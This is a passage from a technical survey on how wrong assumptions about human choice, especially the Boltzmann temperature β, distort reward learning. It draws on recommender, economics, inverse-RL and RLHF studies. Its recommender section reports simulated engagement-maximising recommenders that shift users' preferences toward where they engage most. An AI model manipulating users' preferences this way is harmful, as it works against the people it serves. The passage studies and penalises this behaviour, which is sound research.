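|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 5 | −0.07 | 0.29 |

A system that assumes people are inconsistent (β = 0.2) never acts, and one that assumes they are consistent (β = 5) always does. If a wrong action loses 5, never acting is better than being overconfident. If it loses only 3, overconfidence does little harm, and the cautious system misses almost everything it could have gained.

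When a system asks mostly about one feature and holds its weights to a fixed length, either underestimating or overestimating β can make it rank the features wrongly. The passenger example showed this for an underestimate. For an overestimate, suppose a passenger with β = 1 weights speed at 0.8 and comfort at 0.6, while the system assumes β = 2 and again asks about speed ten times as often as comfort. Its best-fitting weights of length 1 are 0.42 for speed and 0.91 for comfort, so it wrongly ranks comfort above speed.

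If the scale of the reward is not fixed, underestimating β may even be worse than overestimating it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. A wrong β rescales the inferred reward but not the bonus, so the agent balances the two wrongly. For moderate errors, they prove that the loss is at most proportional to (true β / assumed β − 1)², which is 1 when the assumed β is half the true value and 0.25 when it is twice the true value. This is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that underestimating is worse in practice, but it gives no reason to guess low either. Collecting more demonstrations does not remove the loss, whether the assumed β is too high or too low.

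## What happens when the error in temperature depends on what the user prefers?

Assuming one β for all of a person's choices can reverse the order of their preferences, as the example of the questionnaire and the phone app showed. The same would happen with a streaming customer who picks songs casually, with β = 1, and films carefully, with β = 3. If better music recommendations are worth 2 to this customer and better film recommendations are worth 1, a service that assumes β = 1 throughout infers values of 2 for music and 3 for films, so it improves its film recommendations.

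A uniform error would have rescaled both gains and kept their order. The order reverses when the person is more consistent about the smaller gain and the ratio between the two values of β is larger than the ratio between the gains. Here the values of β differ by a factor of 3 and the gains by a factor of 2.

The service can observe whether a choice was about a song or a film, so it could use a different β for each. This is harder if β depends on the preference itself, which the service can't observe. Suppose people who like crime dramas choose more consistently than people who like comedies. The service needs somebody's β to interpret their choices, but that β depends on which genre they like. It can only infer both together, using a curve that assigns a β to every possible preference, and this curve can be right for some preferences and wrong for others.

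### Preferences on a circle

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulation in which β follows such a curve. Recommender systems choose what content people see, and the researchers wanted to predict, before deployment, how a new one would change its users' preferences. They simulated the users because real users' preferences are hidden, so the predictions can't be checked against them directly.

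Each preference in the simulation is a direction on a circle. Each item of content also has a direction, one of 36 spaced 10° apart. In slides for a talk, Carroll and colleagues illustrated the preferences with the labels "Sensationalized news" and "Dry journalism". The match between an item and a preference is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers use this match as the measure of engagement, the value a user gets from an item.

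At each step, the recommender shows a slate, which is a mix of content, and the user picks one item:

P(item) is proportional to (its share of the slate) × exp(β × match)

This is the Boltzmann formula with an extra factor for how common each kind of item is. The value of β peaks at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. If the slate contains equal amounts of every kind of item, a user at 80° picks something within 45° of their preference about 49% of the time, and a user at 270° does so about 86% of the time. The average match is 0.45 for the first user and 0.86 for the second.

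A recommender that is rewarded for engagement therefore gains by moving users towards 270°, where the same slate gets almost twice as much engagement. Carroll and colleagues made β vary because they wanted an environment in which a recommender benefits from manipulating users. They also tested a wrong β curve to check their method.

### What a single choice implies

Suppose a system knows that a user's preference is either 80° or 270° and considers both equally likely. The user sees a slate with equal amounts of everything and picks an item at 175°. This item is 95° away from both candidates, so it matches them equally badly (−0.087). The match alone does not favor either candidate.

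But a consistent person would rarely pick something that far from their preference. The probability of the choice is exp(β × match) divided by its sum over all 36 kinds of content. With β = 1, this is 0.917 / 45.6, or 2.0%. With β = 4, it is 0.706 / 407, or 0.17%. A system that uses the true values of β therefore assigns 80° a probability of 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.17), or 92%.

If the system assumes the same β for both candidates, the probability stays at 50%. If it swaps the two values, it assigns only 8% to 80°. With the same slate, choice and candidates, changing only the assumed β curve moves the system from strongly favoring one candidate to strongly favoring the other.

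A single choice is little evidence, so we should also ask what happens after more of them. The last column of this table shows how often the system considers the wrong candidate more likely after a user at 80° has made ten choices from such slates:

| Assumed β at 80° and at 270° | Probability of 80° after one choice at 175° | Wrong after ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (true) | 92% | less than 0.1% |
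| equal | 50% | less than 2% |
| 4 and 1 (swapped) | 8% | almost half the time |

The second row holds for any equal values, including values that are much too high or too low. When the slate is even and the assumed β is the same everywhere, the most probable preference is simply the one closest to the average direction of the choices. A user's choices scatter evenly to both sides of their preference, so this average converges on the truth. A uniform error therefore affects only the system's confidence. (If the slates are lopsided, even a uniform error can shift the estimate, for the same reason that it misled the system that asked the passenger mostly about speed.)

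With swapped values, the system in the table would eventually get the right answer, but it would need thousands of choices to do so reliably. Other uneven errors can lead it to the wrong answer no matter how many choices it observes. Suppose the candidates are 80° and 120°, and the system assumes β = 4 for users who prefer 80° and β = 1 for users who prefer 120°. The user again prefers 80° and has β = 1. Their choices are widely scattered, and the system assumes that only users who prefer 120° choose so inconsistently. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of 120° by about 2.1 on average, so the system becomes more certain of the wrong preference the more it observes. If it had assumed β = 4 for both candidates, it would have settled on 80°.

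### Learning preferences through an assumed choice rule

The users in the simulation are harder to track than this because their preferences change. Those preferences start at around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. After each slate, a user expects future slates to contain mostly what was most common in that one, and tends to drift towards preferences that such slates would satisfy. The drift is slow because users give nine times as much weight to engagement under their current preferences as under the new ones. Carroll and colleagues adapted these rules from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

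The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten choices each and used 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. In half of the trajectories, the recommender picked at random from a set of slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates otherwise.

They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to infer preferences from the choices. The network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability for every preference the user might have now. The assumed choice rule, including its β curve, turns these probabilities and the next slate into a prediction of what the user will pick. Training adjusts the network so that this prediction gives a higher probability to the item the user picked.

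The network never receives a user's actual preferences, so it relies on the choice rule alone to infer them from data. An error in that rule can therefore directly cause errors in the inferred preferences.

Carroll and colleagues regard such an assumption as almost unavoidable. The Baum–Welch algorithm can learn how a hidden state changes and how it produces observations at the same time. But they explain that it requires linear changes and a hidden state of known size, and they don't expect either condition to hold for people. They also note that their assumption is weaker than those in earlier simulations of preference change, which assumed the entire process was known.

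Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, learn the choice rule from data by estimating the distribution of the random errors together with the preferences. On synthetic data, their method inferred preferences reliably under several choice rules, whereas methods that assumed a rule did well only when it was the right one. But Krause and Oosterhuis assume that all the errors are independent and come from one distribution, so the amount of noise can't depend on the preference. Their model represents each user's taste by a list of numbers, and larger numbers make choices more consistent, which can have the same effect as a higher β. However, each user has only one list, so the model can't capture a β that changes as the user's taste changes.

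### How much a wrong curve hurt the estimates

Carroll and colleagues compared the network's estimates with those of an "oracle", an exact calculation that uses the true rules of preference change. No method could do better than the oracle with the same observations. Using the true β curve, the network predicted users' next preferences nearly as well as the oracle did.

The researchers then trained the network with a second, incorrect β curve. Its estimates were still close to the oracle's, but got worse as the researchers made the curve less accurate. The network's loss on held-out choices (how badly it predicted choices it had not been trained on) also fell as the assumed curve came closer to the true one. This is useful because a designer with real users can measure how well a model predicts choices but not how well it infers preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest using this loss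 to improve a choice model step by step.

They repeated the test on two related tasks. In one, the network had to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and the wrong curve seemed to do even less harm. In the other, it had to estimate which preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that showed random content. The network did somewhat worse overall on this task, which the researchers attribute partly to the change of recommender and partly to the network having only an estimate of the user's initial preferences.

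The result shows that the method tolerates some uneven error in this environment, but it is hard to say how much. The researchers present both β curves and the resulting losses only as charts, with no formula or summary number for the wrong curve. A designer therefore cannot tell from the result whether being wrong about β by a factor of two would be acceptable.

The network may be robust partly because it can remain uncertain. Suppose a user at 80° has β = 1 and the system assumes β = 4 for every user. The user's choices are more scattered than the assumed rule allows for any single preference, but the network can reproduce the scatter by spreading its probability over a wide range on both sides of 80°. The centre of the estimate is then still correct, and the estimate only loses certainty. The system that had to choose between 80° and 120° could not do this.

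The network can't compensate in the same way when the assumed β is too low. Suppose a user at 270° has β = 4 and the system assumes β = 1 for everyone. Even when the network is certain of the preference, the rule predicts an average match of 0.45 from an even slate, while the user's actual choices average 0.86. No output from the network would fit these choices. A β that is too low should therefore be easier to detect from the held-out loss than one that is too high. Carroll and colleagues did not test the two directions separately, so this remains a conjecture.

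### Recommenders trained on simulated users

After estimating preferences, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, and limited each one to six types of slate. They trained some to maximise engagement alone and others to avoid unwanted changes in preferences as well.

They scored a recommender by how well the items users picked matched three sets of preferences. The first is what users want when they choose, so this score is ordinary engagement. The second is what they wanted at the beginning. The third is what they would have wanted by the time they choose if a recommender had shown them random content, which the researchers call their natural preferences. An unpenalised policy is trained on the first score only, and a penalised one on the sum of all three, so we should expect the penalised policy to do well on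 the sum.

The first set of policies trained directly on the simulated users, as if a company experimented on its customers. The unpenalised policy reached an engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a myopic version that considered only the next choice. But the unpenalised policy scored −0.08 on users' initial preferences and −1.09 on their natural ones. Without the recommender's influence, users would on average have slightly disliked the things they ended up picking. When shown random content, most users drifted towards the peak at 80°, while the unpenalised policy drove them towards the one at 270°, where β is highest.

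The penalised policy scored 6.21 on initial preferences and 4.57 on natural ones. Carroll and colleagues describe its engagement as slightly lower than the unpenalised policy's, but at 5.28 it was about 30% lower. The penalty also helped the myopic version, but less, raising its total from 9.69 to 12.90, compared with 16.05 for the penalised policy that planned ahead.

A company would usually not want to train a potentially manipulative policy on real people, and it could not observe the preferences needed to calculate these scores. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second set of policies on the learned model of the users instead. They also used the learned model to estimate the scores of both sets, and compared the estimates with the true values:

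| Policy | Trained on | Engagement: estimated | Engagement: true | Total: estimated | Total: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | users | 5.58 | 7.49 | 8.91 | 6.33 |
| Penalised | users | 5.42 | 5.28 | 14.87 | 16.05 |
| Unpenalised | learned model | 6.49 | 6.40 | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalised | learned model | 5.78 | 5.48 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The researchers emphasise that the learned model correctly gives both penalised policies a much higher total than both unpenalised ones. The model also worked well for training the penalised policy, which achieved a true total of 15.52, close to the 16.05 it reached when trained on the users themselves.

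The estimates are less reliable in other respects. For the unpenalised policy trained on the learned model, the estimated total was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. The engagement estimate was almost exactly right, and most of the error came from the score for natural preferences, which the model estimated at 1.48 when it was really −1.83. A company that checked only engagement, the part it can come closest to measuring, would have concluded that the model was accurate, even though the model had the wrong sign on one of the two scores meant to detect manipulation.

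The model also underestimated how much the penalty reduces engagement. Among the policies trained on users, the penalty reduced engagement by 2.21, but the model estimated a reduction of only 0.16. The penalised policies did better than the unpenalised ones, but the model ranked the two penalised policies in the wrong order. The differences between these two are small (0.28 in the estimates and 0.53 in reality), but the standard errors are all below 0.1.

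All these errors occurred with the correct β curve. Carroll and colleagues used the wrong curve only to test preference estimates, not to train or score policies. Their policy results therefore show how large the errors from a learned model can be when its choice rule is right, but we don't know how much error a wrong rule would add.

### What a wrong curve could do to a policy

An error in the curve might matter more in training than in estimation, because the recommender would be rewarded according to the wrong curve. Suppose the simulator has the two peaks the wrong way round, with β = 4 at 80° and β = 1 at 270°. It then predicts an average match of 0.86 from an even slate for users at 80°, so a policy trained to maximise engagement would be rewarded for shifting users' preferences towards 80°. Real users at 80° would have an average match of only 0.45, so the gain from changing their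 preferences would exist only in the simulator.

If the simulator instead assumes a flat curve, with β = 4 everywhere, a user at 80° seems to engage as much as one at 270°, so there is no advantage in moving people to 270°. A policy trained in this simulator may well be harmless, since manipulation wouldn't increase simulated engagement. But if someone used the simulator to test whether engagement-based training is dangerous, the results would suggest that it is safe, even though the incentive to manipulate would still exist for any recommender that keeps learning from real users.

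The penalty also depends on the curve, because the system has to estimate people's initial preferences from their choices to keep them close to those preferences. If it infers 120° for somebody who started at 80°, as in the earlier example, the penalty holds this person near a preference they never had. Estimates of initial preferences were not very sensitive to the wrong curve, which is somewhat reassuring, but this finding comes from only one incorrect curve in one environment.

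Carroll and colleagues designed their environment so that a policy would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they acknowledge that this will not happen in every real setting. They also expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways. Their users must pick something from every slate, although they note that adding an option to pick nothing would fix this. They mention that one could avoid assuming a choice rule by predicting only behaviour and defining the scores in terms of it. A recommender would then be penalised for changing what people click on, without anyone having to say what those people want. But the scores would no longer distinguish a change in preferences from a change in how carefully people choose.

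In later work β varies, but usually with the question rather than the preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model by Daniels-Koch and Freedman in which β depends on the question and may differ between the people answering it. Horter and colleagues make β depend on the chosen answer as well, so a person who avoids a bias that the question tends to trigger still counts as reliable.

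### When a constant β is uneven in effect

A system can make an uneven error even if its β is fixed. Economists discovered this when they used the Boltzmann formula to measure risk aversion. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) consider a choice between a safe $5 and a gamble with a 10% chance of paying $60 and a 90% chance of paying $1. They value each option with a standard formula that represents the person's risk aversion as a single number. At 0, the person cares only about average winnings, and higher numbers mean a stronger preference for safety.

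With β = 1, the model predicts that somebody with a risk aversion of 0 takes the gamble 87% of the time, and somebody with 0.75 takes it 22% of the time. That drop makes sense, but the probability then rises to 33% at a risk aversion of 2 and 44% at 5, so the model has an extremely cautious person taking the gamble twice as often as a moderately cautious one.

This happens because the risk-aversion number also affects the size of the values. The $5 is worth 1.27 more than the gamble to a person with a risk aversion of 0.75, but only 0.22 more to a person with a risk aversion of 5, even though the second person dislikes the gamble more. The random errors stay the same size while the gap shrinks, so they determine more of the choices. Holding β constant has the same effect here as assuming that more cautious people are less consistent.

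This also means that choices may not reveal the preference. Someone who takes this gamble a third of the time could have a risk aversion of 0.32 or 2, and repeating the question would not settle which. Apesteguia and Ballester show that when one gamble is riskier than another, there is always a threshold of risk aversion beyond which a more cautious person is more likely to choose the riskier one. This holds for both standard formulas for risk aversion and for any distribution of independent errors, so switching from Gumbel errors to normal ones does not help. Raising the payoffs makes the problem worse, because it moves that threshold closer to the level at which the person is indifferent between the gambles.

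One solution is the "random parameter" model, which puts the randomness in the person's preference instead of in the values of the options. Their risk aversion fluctuates a little from one choice to the next, and they always pick the option that is best given their risk aversion at that moment. A more cautious person is then always less likely to take the riskier gamble, unless everybody would make the same choice.

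Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to data from an earlier experiment with 253 people. The group's estimated risk aversion was 0.66 under the usual model and 0.75 under the random parameter model. For the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The estimates therefore differ most for people with the strongest preferences, as the theory predicts, which makes this kind of error hard to correct with a single adjustment. For impatience, measured in the same way, the estimates were almost identical at 0.27 and 0.26, because the problem arises there only when payments are much further in the future than those in typical experiments.

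These choices are real, unlike those in the recommender study, but the experiment has no independent measure of how cautious the participants were. The gap between the estimates therefore shows that the result depends on where the model puts the noise, but not which model is closer to the truth. Economists also disagree about how much to demand of a choice model. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) accepts the criticism as valid but argues that it may have gone too far, because requiring more caution to always mean fewer risky choices may be too strict.

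## What happens when the choice model is wrong in more than its temperature?

Suppose a walker can go to a kiosk four steps away, which is worth 1 to them, or to a restaurant six steps away, which is worth 4. They never look more than four steps ahead, so they go to the kiosk every time. They would do the same if the restaurant were worth nothing, so their choices contain no information about the restaurant's value.

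A system that assumes the Boltzmann rule draws a conclusion anyway. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that the restaurant is worth 4 or that it is worth 0, and gives each a 50% probability. With β = 10, one walk to the kiosk makes it virtually certain that the restaurant is worth 0. With β = 0.1, one walk raises the probability that the restaurant is worth 0 to only 55%, but ten walks raise it to 89%. The correct answer is 50% after any number of walks. Lowering β slows the mistake, but only β = 0 prevents it, and then the system can't learn anything from anybody.

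*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example, simplified here, in which an agent crosses a small grid of ice with holes to avoid and two rewards to reach, one higher on the grid than the other. If the agent plans at most four steps ahead, it considers only the lower reward and heads there. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take that route only if the lower reward were not much smaller than the upper one, so a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the agent doesn't much want the upper one. This mistake is unfortunate for an assistant that can plan further ahead than the person, because it could help most with distant rewards.

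### Building biases into the planning equation

Chan and colleagues worked with simulated people, whose true reward functions they knew. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the long-run value V of a situation s for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over a of [sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ × V(s′))]

For each action a, the planner considers every situation s′ that might follow and its probability P. It adds the immediate reward r to the value of what comes later, discounted by γ, and then picks the action with the highest average. Changing one part of the equation at a time gives eight kinds of irrational planner:

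| Part changed | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| max | a Boltzmann-weighted average | makes random errors |
| P | likely outcomes become more likely, or all outcomes more equal | misjudges how much control they have |
| P | good or bad outcomes become more likely | is optimistic or pessimistic |
| r | large rewards shrink and losses get their own weight | is loss-averse and insensitive to size |
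| + | the peak reward replaces the total | judges an experience by its most intense moment |
| γ | a lower γ, a cut-off after some number of steps, or hyperbolic discounting | is short-sighted, in three different ways |

The researchers then generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The system observed the simulated person for up to 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each reward function, so approximation errors could not affect the result.

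The system's score is its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function. Spreading the probability evenly over all 64 reward functions gives a log loss of 4.16. A system that is confident in the wrong reward function can do much worse. If it gives the true one a probability of only 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9.

Chan and colleagues compared a system that knew how a person was irrational with one that assumed the Boltzmann rule with β = 10. The wrong model harmed inference much more than the type of irrationality affected it when the system modelled each type correctly. In some cases, the system with the wrong model would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. They also found a large loss from the wrong model in a simulation of a car merging into traffic.

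Overconfidence may explain part of this loss, because with β at 10 the system treats even small departures from the best plan as strong evidence. A lower β might have reduced the loss. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests, a fitted β helped with short-sighted people but not with optimists.

A designer can do better than the Boltzmann rule without a perfect model of the bias. In many of the random problems, a system given the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two types of short-sightedness was also less harmful than assuming Boltzmann rationality, whether the system treated somebody who ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps as somebody who discounts the future steeply, or the reverse. But each simulated person had exactly one bias, which was the same in every situation, whereas real people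 have a mixture.

### When a known bias helps

In Chan and colleagues' car simulation, perfectly rational drivers were harder to learn from than drivers who planned less far ahead, although the researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. A driver wants to move into the right lane, where two other cars are travelling more slowly than the driver would like. The driver's reward function puts one of four possible weights on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever that weight is, so a learner can infer almost nothing about the weight from the manoeuvre. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if the weight is low, but goes off the road to overtake the front car if it is high enough.

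Identifying one of four equally likely weights takes 1.39 units of information (using natural logarithms). The system gained 0.70 units from drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.56 from those who planned five, and only 0.004 from those who planned seven. A second inference method, which returns a single best-fitting reward function, gave a similar result. Its estimate was nearly parallel to the true weights for the three-step driver (cosine 0.999) but not for the seven-step driver (cosine 0.35). In all these tests, the system knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned.

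Random errors can be informative too. Somebody who always picks the better of two options shows which one is better but not by how much. Somebody who follows the Boltzmann rule errs less often when the difference in value is larger, so their error rate shows how large it is. Chan and colleagues use this to prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can identify the reward function completely in cases where perfectly rational behaviour contains no information about it.

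The proof concerns the information in a person's exact choice probabilities, which a system could learn only from unlimited data. With β = 1 and a gap of 10, the person errs about once in 22,000 choices, so the system would have to observe a very large number of choices to distinguish this gap from a gap of 11. The system also has to know β, because the choices alone determine only the product of β and the gap.

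In the random decision problems, every irrationality except the loss-averse one had at least one setting at which the system learned more than it did from a perfect planner. With 30 steps of behaviour, fairly strong optimism was the most informative. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they did not try this with real people. Such training would also make the demonstrations worse examples to copy.

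### A wrong belief about what the person could have done

A system can misjudge more than the person's planning. Steinhardt and Evans pointed out in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that mismatches also arise in parts of the model unrelated to bias, such as the list of options, as in the example of the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues study errors in the robot's list of the person's options. They sort these errors by whether the person could have chosen the best option and by whether the list omits some of the person's options, includes options the person didn't have, or does both. They leave out cases where the person picks something not on the list, because the robot could then switch to a safe default.

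Their experiments used four grids of 20 by 20 squares containing varying amounts of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their list, and the robot had to infer how much the person minded lava and how much they minded each extra step. It then planned its own route. Regret here means the true reward lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. A wrong list can also lead to a better route by luck, in which case regret is negative. There were 24 trials for each type of error:

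| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's list | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | lacks some options | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | has extra options | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | both | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| No | has extra options | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| No | both | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was 0 for every type of error, so a wrong list usually did not change the robot's route enough to matter. Every average was within two standard errors of zero. The types differed most clearly in their highest regret, which was 24.7 for the last type and 1.6 for the one above it.

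The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if both errors are equally likely and the person would choose the same thing from either list. The robot's plan then depends only on the list it uses, so whatever it loses by using list X when Y is correct, it gains by using Y when X is correct. The result does not apply to a designer whose lists are always wrong in the same direction.

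The disasters in the last row happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person has only two routes available, both long and with a lot of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains this route and some shorter ones with less lava, but not the route that the person rejected. The robot infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when the person actually dislikes both.

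Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of a long list of options. If the list includes everything the person could have done, it also includes whatever they rejected, so as long as they had more than one option, their choice can't be the worst on the list. When the researchers added the rejected route and some others to the list in their example, the robot correctly inferred that the person dislikes lava, but it still inferred that they like long walks.

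The protection can be much weaker than this. Suppose the person can choose between routes with 9 and 10 units of lava and takes the first. The robot assumes β = 1 and thinks it equally likely that each unit of lava is worth −1 or +1 to the person:

| Routes on the robot's list, by units of lava | Probability that the person dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 9 and 10 (correct) | 73% |
| 1, 3 and 9 | 0.03% |
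| 1, 3, 9 and 10 | 0.1% |

Adding the rejected route hardly helps, because the robot still believes the person turned down two much better routes. A higher β doesn't help either.

A long list can also mislead a robot in a more natural situation. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considers only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The robot's list has one extra route, which avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The robot treats the person's long walk through lava as a deliberate choice over this route, which results in a regret of 0.67.

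A longer list also makes it less likely that the person will pick something that isn't on it, and only such a choice would reveal the error. So the advice is sound as protection against the worst cases, but asking the person what they could have done, which the researchers also propose, would address the cause of the error.

### Options that are nearly the same

A long list of options often contains several versions of the same one, and the Boltzmann rule counts each version separately. This is the problem of the pony and the two bicycles from the first section. It is especially common in robotics, where changing any route by a few millimetres produces a new one.

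*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If there is one route on each side and the person has no preference, the Boltzmann rule predicts a 50% chance of going left. With three nearly identical routes on the right, the prediction falls to 25%, although neither the person nor the obstacle has changed.

The researchers' correction divides each option's weight by the number of options like it:

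P(c) is proportional to exp(β × v(c)) / [sum of similarity(c, c′) over all the options c′]

The similarity is 1 for identical options and close to 0 for very different ones. The weight of each of the three routes on the right is then divided by about 3, which brings the probability of the left route back to 50%. The researchers report that the corrected rule explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann rule in a user study.

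The same problem can reverse what a language model learns from human choices. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine that 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% another. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train language models on people's choices, and IIA is Luce's axiom of independence from irrelevant alternatives.) When people choose between one answer of each kind, the fitted reward is higher for the majority's kind. When they choose among two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority divides evenly between its two answers, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The fitted reward is then 0.29 higher for the answer that most people like less.

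This gets worse as the language model gets better at producing what most people want, because more of the answers people choose among then split the majority's votes. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for how large the majority must be to prevent this in their two-group example. If people choose among four answers and the model produces the majority's preferred kind 80% of the time, training favors the minority's kind whenever the majority is below 66%.

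They also tested this with generated text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with GPT-3.5 usually giving a shorter answer and GPT-4 more background. GPT-4 also simulated annotators who preferred an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but less than half the time when trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The GPT-3.5 answer won only about 30% of the choices from these sets, but the Boltzmann rule predicts 25% for each of four equally good answers, so the reward model rated it above the others. The experiment used a single question and no human annotators, but the arithmetic behind the result doesn't depend on the question or on who does the annotating.

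Showing people only two answers at a time prevents this kind of vote splitting, but near-duplicates can still change the result if people disagree with each other. Suppose a system learns from three groups who compare descriptions of Paris that focus on art, romance or food:

- 45% prefer art to romance and romance to food.
- 40% prefer romance to food and food to art.
- 15% prefer art to food and food to romance.

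If people compare every pair equally often, the standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks the descriptions by their average win rate. Romance wins 62.5% of its comparisons and art 60%, so romance comes first. Suppose we add a second description of art that everyone considers exactly as good as the first. Romance loses to each of them 60% of the time, so its average falls to 55%. Art ties with its copy, so its average falls only to 56.7%, and art now comes first. Nobody in this example makes a mistake, so the reversal comes from modeling a divided group as one person rather than from noise.

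Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit lacks robustness to approximate clones, which requires that adding a near-duplicate of an option hardly changes the learned reward. They achieve this robustness by weighting each option by the share of all possible options that are closer to it than to any other in the data, so two near-duplicates share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In a test with descriptions of Paris, where a language model played three types of annotator, adding near-duplicates moved art ahead of romance under the standard fit but barely changed the rewards under the weighted fit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats this robustness as a natural first benchmark for reward learning.

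Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, while a typical answer from a language model appears in only one comparison. A robust result can still be the wrong one. In the example above, the weighted fit would rank romance first with or without the copy, even though 60% of people like art best.

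Both corrections replace the assumption that all options are distinct with an assumption about which ones are alike. Procaccia and colleagues measure likeness by the distance between numerical representations of the texts. Two answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close on such a measure, though people would hardly consider them duplicates.

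## How large can the error in the learned reward be?

No choice model will ever describe a person exactly, so a designer needs to know how much error in the learned reward function a small error in the model can cause. If it causes only a small error, each improvement to the model helps, but if even a tiny error can make the learned reward function completely wrong, an improvement may not help at all.

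*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) concludes that small errors in the human model usually lead to small errors in the learned reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Both conclusions rest on proofs, and they differ because the papers measure errors differently and allow different reward functions.

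### Measuring the error in the model

Hong and colleagues measure how far a choice model is from a person's true behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all options c of P_true(c) × ln(P_true(c) / P_assumed(c))

Suppose tea is worth 1 more than coffee to a person with β = 2, who picks tea 88% of the time. A model with the correct gap but β = 1 predicts 73%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predicted probabilities from the true ones is 0.88 × ln(0.88 / 0.73) + 0.12 × ln(0.12 / 0.27), or about 0.067. It would be 0 if the probabilities matched. Over 100 choices, this divergence means that the record is typically about 800 times as likely under the true probabilities as under the predicted ones. The divergence is infinite if the person sometimes makes a choice to which the model assigns zero probability.

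In a longer task, the divergence varies with the situation and the reward function. Hong and colleagues use two versions of it. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all situations and reward functions, so it is small only if the model is nearly right everywhere. The weighted divergence uses only the true reward function and averages over the situations the person encounters.

The error in the learned reward can be measured as the squared distance between the true and learned parameters. In the tea example, the system learns a gap of 2 instead of 1, so the squared error is 1.

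### How a tiny error can ruin the result

Their first theorem shows that when the options form a continuum, like the positions of a joystick, even a small error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the learned reward. For any assumed model, any set of recorded choices and any limit on the worst-case divergence, however small, we can describe a person who stays within that limit and for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half of the largest possible value. Every recorded choice is the single most likely one for this person, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

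Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice of a number between 0 and 1, which we can think of as the position of a slider. The reward function has one parameter, θ, the position the person likes best. The system assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and infers from a choice near 1 that θ is near 1.

In fact, this person's θ is near 0. They follow the Boltzmann rule, except that they are a billion times more likely than it predicts to pick a position in a tiny range around the observed one. People with other values of θ do not have this quirk. Someone who knew about it would infer from the same choice that θ is near 0.

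The quirk barely affects the divergence. If the observed position is 0.99 and the range is a trillionth of the slider wide, the person picks a position in that range about once in 1,700 tries. The divergence is then 0.012, less than a fifth of the divergence in the tea example, but the error in θ is almost as large as it can be.

Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the proof tailors the person to the data. In the slider example, a few more choices would probably reveal the error, since this person picks a position outside the tiny range 99.94% of the time. The theorem covers larger data sets only by giving the person a separate quirk at every position the system recorded.

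### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × weighted divergence

If a better model halves the divergence, it also halves this limit on the error.

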